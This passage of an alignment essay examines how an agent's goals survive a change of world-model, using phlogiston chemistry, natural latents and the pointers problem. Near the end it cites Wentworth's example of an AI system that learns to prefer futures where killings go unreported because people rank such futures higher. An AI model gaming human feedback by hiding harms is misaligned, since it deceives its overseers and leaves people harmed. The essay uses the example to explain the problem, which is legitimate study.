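The result also holds approximately. Suppose the two gases are equally likely and each test independently gives the wrong result one time in a hundred. Seeing the candle then leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about which gas is in the tank, where a fair coin toss has one bit. The theorem implies that any new variable that fully explains the link between the tests leaves at most about 0.16 bits, roughly the uncertainty left after a guess that is wrong one time in forty.

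This lets the agent start from a state of its new model, work out what the old variable would have been, and read off the score. The agent also doesn't have to choose between rival counterparts, because two natural latents for the same pair of observations always determine each other.

Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one portion gives us almost no information about the state of a distant one. This may help explain why physicists could keep temperature when they gave up caloric. A physicist who had never heard of either would still need a variable from which the temperature could be calculated to predict one part of the gas from another.

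The theorem might let researchers look for an agent's old concepts inside its new world-model. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes an observer, Alice, who thinks in terms of the bias of a die, and an interpretability researcher, who studies the inside of a neural network. If the researcher finds a pattern of activity that links two sets of rolls, and can estimate it from either set alone, the pattern carries approximately the same information as Alice's "bias".

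### Would "phlogiston" and "belief" carry over?

Agreement is the hardest condition for a discarded theory to meet, since people usually discard a theory because it made wrong predictions. But the two models have to agree only about the chosen observations. According to Chang, Kitcher grants that the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's theory at first accounted for the evidence about equally well, and argues that the phlogiston theory failed when chemists measured weights in the 1780s. The candle and the mouse involve no weighing, so both theories can agree about them. However, a participant in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* warns that when the models agree only approximately, the theorems may not hold even approximately.

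"Dephlogisticated air" comes close to meeting all three conditions, but "phlogiston" does less well. One could let X₁ be whether a substance burns in air, X₂ be whether it turns a calx back into a metal, and the latent variable be "rich in phlogiston." Charcoal does both. But fine iron powder burns in a candle flame and an iron nail does not, so burning is not a reliable sign of how much phlogiston the old chemists would have attributed to a substance. The redundancy condition therefore holds only roughly.

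If "rich in phlogiston" were a natural latent, the theorem would guarantee that modern chemists can draw the same distinction between substances that are rich in phlogiston and substances that are not, probably in terms of reducing power. This would not show that phlogiston exists, because someone who thinks phlogiston had to be a material that leaves burning bodies could accept the guarantee and still deny that phlogiston ever existed.

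In *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, Ladyman (2011) reaches a similar position from the history of science. He argues that phlogiston theory described some of the causal structure of the world correctly and that some of its central terms can be regarded as referring. But he concludes that whether they refer is not central to answering arguments against scientific realism. It is also not central to the agent's problem, because if the agent's utility depends only on a distinction that the new model preserves, the agent can go on acting as before without settling whether the old term referred.

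For belief, X₁ could be what Granny says when someone asks where the beer is, and X₂ could be where she goes to fetch one. The latent variable is where she believes the beer is. If she is honest and thirsty, we can infer it from either her answer or where she goes. If she isn't thirsty, she won't go to fetch a beer, so X₂ won't reveal her belief. Wentworth and Lorell reduce this kind of problem by grouping many observations together, such as the first 500 rolls of a die and the next 500. Similarly, a month of Granny's talk and a month of her behaviour might each reveal most of her stable beliefs.

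If they do, any theory of the brain that explains why Granny's talk fits her behaviour would have to contain something that determines where she believes the beer is. Lycan expected psychologists to find something of the sort. But the theorem would not show that each belief is a separate state, since a network that stores everything across the same connections could also determine this.

The conditions would also fail for some people. Mrs. T said that McKinley had been assassinated, but nothing else she said showed that she thought he was dead. Her answer and her other remarks were no longer evidence of a single belief, so there was no natural latent for a new theory to preserve.

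These applications to phlogiston and belief are all informal. In June 2026, *A Test Suite for Concepts* complained that writers on natural latents give too few worked examples and do a lot of hand-waving when they connect the mathematics to actual concepts. The laboratory example keeps the mathematics easy by allowing only two gases. Nobody has measured how close a rich concept such as belief comes to satisfying the conditions.

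### What remains for the designers to choose

In the old model, the gas in the tank has two features that always go together: it keeps candles burning and mice alive, and it has lost its phlogiston. In the new model it has only the first, because nothing has lost any phlogiston. The theorem shows that a variable for the first feature survives, but not that the agent should value that feature and disregard the other. If the designers wanted the gas for patients, the agent should clearly value the first feature. If they were collectors who wanted chemically pure air because they thought phlogiston was a contaminant, they might decide that pure nitrogen would do just as well.

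The designers also choose which observations to compare. If they test both jars with limewater, which turns milky in carbon dioxide, the natural latent is whether the tank contains carbon dioxide. This variable may carry over as reliably as the one the candle and the mouse reveal, but trying to maximise it would give the agent a very different goal.

Where no natural latent exists, the new model may contain several equally good counterparts for an old variable, as it did for the robot with the door that was ajar. We can't use the theorem to choose among them, because the old and new models make different predictions about the sensor. The old model has no door state in which the sensor reads "bright" half the time.

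De Blanc expected programmers to make such choices before turning the agent on. A program would translate the utility function in advance for every model the agent might come to accept. Such an agent never faces a choice in its crisis, because its program already contains the utilities of the new states, and anyone who reads the program can work out what the agent will do. But the result depends on the method its designers chose, and they could have chosen another. De Blanc also considered giving utilities to only some states of a single model and letting the agent generalise to the rest, but then the designers would have to choose how it generalises.

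So the outcome can be both a fact about the agent and a choice for its designers. The choice would rarely be arbitrary, since designers usually have reasons to prefer one result. But they may fail to make it if they don't realise that two features might not occur together. The designers of the laboratory agent believed in phlogiston, so they could not have been expected to say what should happen if there was none.

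### An agent that chooses its own rule

If the designers left no rule, the agent might choose one itself. An agent normally chooses whatever scores highest by its utility function, so it could estimate how much dephlogisticated air it would collect if it adopted each rule. But to do this, it already has to know what counts as dephlogisticated air.

Suppose the agent considers three rules: only oxygen counts, nothing counts, or every gas counts. It will heat the calx if it adopts the first, toss a coin if it adopts the second, and heat the chalk if it adopts the third. The table shows the expected score of adopting each rule.

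| Rule by which the agent judges | Adopting "only oxygen counts" | Adopting "nothing counts" | Adopting "every gas counts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only oxygen counts | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Nothing counts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every gas counts | 10 | 20 | 30 |

An agent that judges by oxygen will adopt the oxygen rule, and one that judges by the total amount of gas will adopt the rule that every gas counts. One that judges by the rule that nothing counts has no reason to adopt one rule over another. An agent could try to choose the rule by which it judges, but it would need a further rule to make that choice, and it would face the same three candidates at every level.

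Going back to the old world-model does not help the agent choose among the three rules. In the old chemistry, dephlogisticated air is the gas in the designers' jar, it is air that has lost its phlogiston, and it is the only air that contains none. All three rules therefore give 10 points for heating the calx and 0 for heating the chalk. They differ only if modern chemistry is true, and the agent's original goal did not score the states of modern chemistry.

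A real program cannot choose every rule it uses. At some level it applies a rule that its designers wrote or that training produced. Letting the agent choose for itself therefore only moves the designers' decision to a higher level, where it is harder to notice. The same could be said of people, who do not choose all their values on the basis of other values.

The regress can also stop earlier if the agent has another goal that survived the change of theory. Suppose its designers had also told it to keep patients alive, and said that the gas was for them. The agent still knows what a patient is, and it can see that patients live longer if it collects oxygen, so it has a good reason to adopt the oxygen rule. But it has this reason only because the gas was a means to another goal. If it had valued dephlogisticated air for its own sake, the goal about patients would give it a reason to collect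 oxygen, but no reason to think that collecting oxygen satisfied its goal about dephlogisticated air.

### Asking people whose own concepts are unsettled

*The Pointers Problem* explains why an agent can face the same difficulty again if it asks its users what they want. People mostly value things that they infer rather than observe, such as the happiness of someone they will never meet. So their values, like the agent's original goal, depend on latent variables in a model of the world, and that model may be wrong. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. She wants them to actually be happy, not just to think that they are, so an AI system can't satisfy her by deceiving her. But if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the system should do.

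He calls this the *pointers problem*, the question of which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model, and what it means for them to correspond. Designers can improve an AI system's model, but they can't choose the person's. If the system adopts the person's model, it will make bad predictions, but its own, better model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the person values.

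Wentworth does not think the problem is hopeless. An alien with a very different picture of the world could still notice that trees resemble each other, and that it can learn about one tree by examining another. A person's concept of a tree would therefore have a counterpart in the alien's model, but Wentworth thinks the person's concept of a ghost probably would not. "Star" and "phlogiston" differ in the same way, although Wentworth does not compare his examples to discarded theories of chemistry or mention a parallel with Stich.

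How the agent asks also matters. It could ask people to rank pictures of possible futures. In Wentworth's example, people give a low rank to futures in which they notice mass graves on the news, and the AI system learns to prefer futures in which killings go unreported. The agent could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those. But people may be unable to predict the results, and some actions may not fit their model at all. Wentworth suggests that genetic engineering might not have made sense to a premodern thinker. The laboratory agent would have the same trouble if it asked a believer in phlogiston whether she would like more electrons.

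The agent would do better to tell its users about the new chemistry first, and then ask what to collect. Users who wanted the gas for patients would all tell it to collect oxygen. How informed people would answer is a fact about them, which the agent could discover in this case. Neither the agent nor its users would have to know what "dephlogisticated air" had referred to.

Some people would disagree even if they had all the information. Suppose an agent's goal is to give people true beliefs, and it asks Anna and Ben, who accept the same findings about the brain, what that goal requires. Anna says the pattern across the network is a belief, so the agent should make sure the pattern is accurate. Ben says there are no beliefs, so the goal is empty. Asking them again would not uncover an answer they had been hiding. If the experiments on "catoblepas" are any guide, the same person might even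 answer differently when the question is worded another way.

De Blanc suggested finding out how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes, so that an agent could do the same. That would be useful, but people do it in different ways and sometimes regret it. A believer who loses her faith may stop caring about charity, or may decide she had cared about the poor all along. Before an agent can defer to people, its designers have to decide which people it should copy, and whether it should follow what they do or what they would approve of after thinking it over.

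An agent that defers to both Anna and Ben could still act when their disagreement makes no difference. Both want Granny to find the beer, so the agent can tell her it is in the fridge, whether or not she will then believe it.
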